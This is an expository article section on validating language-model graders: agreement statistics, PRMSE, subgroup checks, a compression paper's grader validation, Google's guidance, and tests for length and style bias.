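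The third limit catches the style bias at first. The grader in the earlier example gave an extra half point to polished answers, which made up half the sample, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the human scores. But its mean score is 0.25 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, too high, so it narrowly fails this limit. However, test developers often rescale machine scores to match the human mean. This removes the overall difference, but polished answers still score 0.25 points too high and plain ones 0.25 points too low.

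Casabianca and colleagues explore another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It allows for the fact that a single human rating is itself noisy:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true score)

The true score is the average that a response would get from a very large number of raters. Researchers can estimate its variance if people have scored some responses twice. A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the average score. One test item in the memorandum looked fine on the usual measures, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but had a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE has no agreed pass mark, and it wouldn't catch the polish bonus either, because the rescaled grader would have a PRMSE of about 0.97.

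Subgroup evidence is the part of the framework that could expose a style effect. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined essays from the GRE, an American entrance test for postgraduate study. For certain demographic groups, the average score from ETS's e-rater engine differed notably from the average human score. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, e-rater was less severe than people on language errors, overvalued organisation and development, and occasionally undervalued content.

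E-rater combines measured features of an essay, so it is easier to trace what it rewards than it is with the language models that grade AI systems today. The investigation began by comparing mean differences between groups of writers and led to features of presentation. A developer can run the same check on AI systems instead of demographic groups. In the polish example, if one system wrote all the polished answers, a limit of 0.15 would fail the grader on both systems, because it would score one too high and the other too low. If the systems were only 0.1 standard deviations apart, the limit would have to be tighter.

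### A research validation in detail

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) give an example of a careful check in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, an ordinary research paper whose subject isn't grading. (This is Junyi Ye, not the Ye of the CALM framework.) They compress language models to make them cheaper to run, either by storing parameters with less precision or by removing some of them. Compression methods often use a small sample of text as a guide, and the researchers wanted to know whether financial text works better than general text for a model that will answer financial questions.

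On three of the ten test sets, the models answer numerical questions in free text, and DeepSeek V4 Pro decides whether each answer is right. It accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.146 and 14.6%. The validation had three steps.

A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, first graded 3,000 of the same responses without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. The two agreed on 91.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.76.

One of the researchers then labelled all 252 responses on which the graders disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, following written rules and without seeing the graders' verdicts or which compressed model had produced each response. After the researchers weighted the two groups by how common agreement and disagreement were, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. When the graders disagreed, the human agreed with DeepSeek three times out of five.

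Claude re-graded every compressed model. The scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the calibration texts stayed significant and in the same direction.

By the human labels, DeepSeek was wrong on 8.6% of responses. DeepSeek and Claude disagreed on 8.4% of responses, and DeepSeek was wrong on about two-fifths of those, which accounts for about 3.4 points of its error rate. The remaining 5.2 points are responses on which both graders gave the same verdict and the human gave the other one. Claude therefore shared about 60% of DeepSeek's apparent errors, and a comparison between the two models would have counted all of these as successes.

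The reported kappas are harder to interpret. DeepSeek agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83, and the two graders agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 49% in the first comparison and 65% in the second, which can't both come from the same pool of responses. The two kappas probably use different weightings.

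The third step is the most useful for deciding which results to trust. The absolute accuracy of any one model is uncertain by up to 15 points, because the choice of grader can change it by that much. The comparisons are more reliable, partly because many of the differences are so large. For example, removing parameters cut accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 points.

But the shift wasn't the same everywhere. If one compressed model gained 4 points and another gained 15, the gap between them changed by 11 points even though no answer changed. The check supports the differences that were already significant under DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether differences that looked negligible would have stayed that way.

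The researchers also argue that DeepSeek's strictness makes their estimates conservative, since it tends to reject answers that the human accepts. That holds if DeepSeek rejects good answers at the same rate for every compressed model. The financial calibration text had the same format as the test questions, so the models that used it may have stated their answers more cleanly. If DeepSeek was more likely to reject a correct answer in a messy response, part of the measured recovery would come from better presentation. Comparing human and grader verdicts for each compressed model could test this, but there are too few labels. Llama 3.1 8B alone appears in 17 versions, including the uncompressed one, so even if all 504 labels went to that model, each version would get only about 30.

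Some evaluations avoid the problem of style bias by scoring models against real outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks models for the probability of future events taken from prediction markets, such as a team winning a championship. The published evaluation covers 1,367 events that had since been decided. Each model also writes a short rationale, but only its probabilities count towards the quantitative results, so a fluent rationale can't raise its scores and no grader has to be validated for them. Judging how well the models reason would require a grader, which would raise the same questions about style.

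### What guidance recommends

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing model graders. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends that developers grade the same output several times to see whether the score is stable, compare the grader with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and use several graders instead of one.

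The advice on chance correction addresses a common failure, in which graders accept wrong answers along with correct ones. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models grade feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. The graders accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong items. If 90% of the feedback in a test set were correct, a grader with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with people on about 89% of items, while one that accepted everything would agree on 90%. The first grader's kappa would be about 0.25.

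Google's guidance lists a preference for long answers and the influence of grammar and formatting among the known biases. The first of its three checks can't detect these biases, because a grader that always adds half a point for bullets can still give stable scores. The second can detect them only if the developer splits the comparison by style or by system.

The third part helps more. It includes using a separate grader for each criterion, so that a tidy layout is less likely to raise the accuracy mark, and comparing at least two different models on the same output. If two graders disagree more on one system's answers than on another's, something about those answers affects them differently. But if both graders give long answers higher marks, they will agree, as DeepSeek and Claude did on most of DeepSeek's apparent errors.

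Separate criteria are also useful only if the overall verdict follows from them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how well a grader's overall verdict can be derived from its own scores on the rubric's criteria, which it calls schematic adherence. It found that many widely used graders didn't follow their assigned rubrics faithfully. When the criteria explain little of the verdict, something else influences it, plausibly style. The measure needs no human ratings, so a developer can run it before paying for any.

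Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* describes a simpler routine. The developer adjusts the grader's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then tests it on new inputs, because a prompt tuned to a small set of human verdicts may not work on others. Closer agreement with people doesn't guarantee less style bias. For example, Soumik's combined prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people but didn't reduce its bias towards markdown.

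A Google engineering post from the same month describes a case where presentation distorted a score in a way that none of these statistics would catch. According to *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* (roughly, "How do you tell whether an AI agent's behaviour is appropriate or out of control?"), from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Google was testing an add-on that helps coding agents operate its cloud services. One criterion was whether the agent had checked a command's syntax before running it. The grader read only the agent's final message. In a test with 11 prompts, the grader failed three runs that had met the criteria, because an agent can do the check without mentioning it.

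A system that described its work in detail would have scored higher than an equally careful one that didn't. Google addressed this by showing the grader the record of the agent's actions. Google also recommends a set of cases for which experts have defined the correct behaviour, which developers run again whenever the model, the tools or the surrounding software changes.

The UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework, by Dubois and colleagues, is a research method and doesn't set requirements for developers. Even so, it addresses style more directly than the others, because it estimates how strongly model and human graders each respond to length. The testing tool from Dev and colleagues at RAND goes further in one respect by altering the answers themselves.

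### Which validations could have caught a style effect

The table compares these approaches with two studies from earlier sections that did test for style.

| Validation | Comparison with people | Human raters | Style or rewriting test | Check for each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Correlation of 0.80, then kappa near the human average | Three experts per answer | None | None |
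| Calderon and colleagues | Must beat at least half the raters | Three or more, on 50–100 items | None | None |
| Essay-scoring limits | Weighted kappa of 0.70, mean difference under 0.15 | Trained raters, with some essays scored twice | None | By demographic group |
| *Damage Predicts Recovery* | 91.4% agreement | One of the researchers, blind, on 504 responses | None | Second grader re-scored every model |
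| Google's three-part advice | Chance-corrected agreement | Experts | None, but separate graders for each criterion | None |
| Williams and colleagues (Rwanda) | Equivalent to doctors on up to 4 of 11 criteria | Six doctors, with some scores negotiated | Effect of length on doctors and graders | Doctors rated every source of answers |
| Amirshahi and colleagues (peer reviews) | None for the scores | Three students compared 50 pairs for meaning | Six rewrites of each review | None |

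Only the last two validations, as designed, could have revealed a preference for length or polish. In the Rwandan study, the grader that matched the doctors on the most criteria also over-rewarded length, and the checks in the first two rows would miss that bias. The peer-review study has no human scores, so it is unclear how much of each shift was deserved.

Companies' validation methods vary just as much. Walsh and Ivan tested their company's exam grader with padded answers. OpenAI compared the judgments of HealthBench's grader with those of physicians, and later added the length penalty in HealthBench Professional. OpenAI seems to have concluded that long answers can raise the overall score even when the grader's judgments match physicians' on each criterion.

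A style test would often take little work to add. In the compression study, correctness depends on a number that the researchers already have. They could have had a model rewrite a few hundred responses, making some tidier and some rougher without changing the final number, and then had DeepSeek grade the rewrites. A program could confirm that the number was the same, so checking that the meaning was unchanged would take far less reading than it does for an essay. If DeepSeek accepted more of the tidier versions, some of the recovery the researchers measured might come from cleaner answers.
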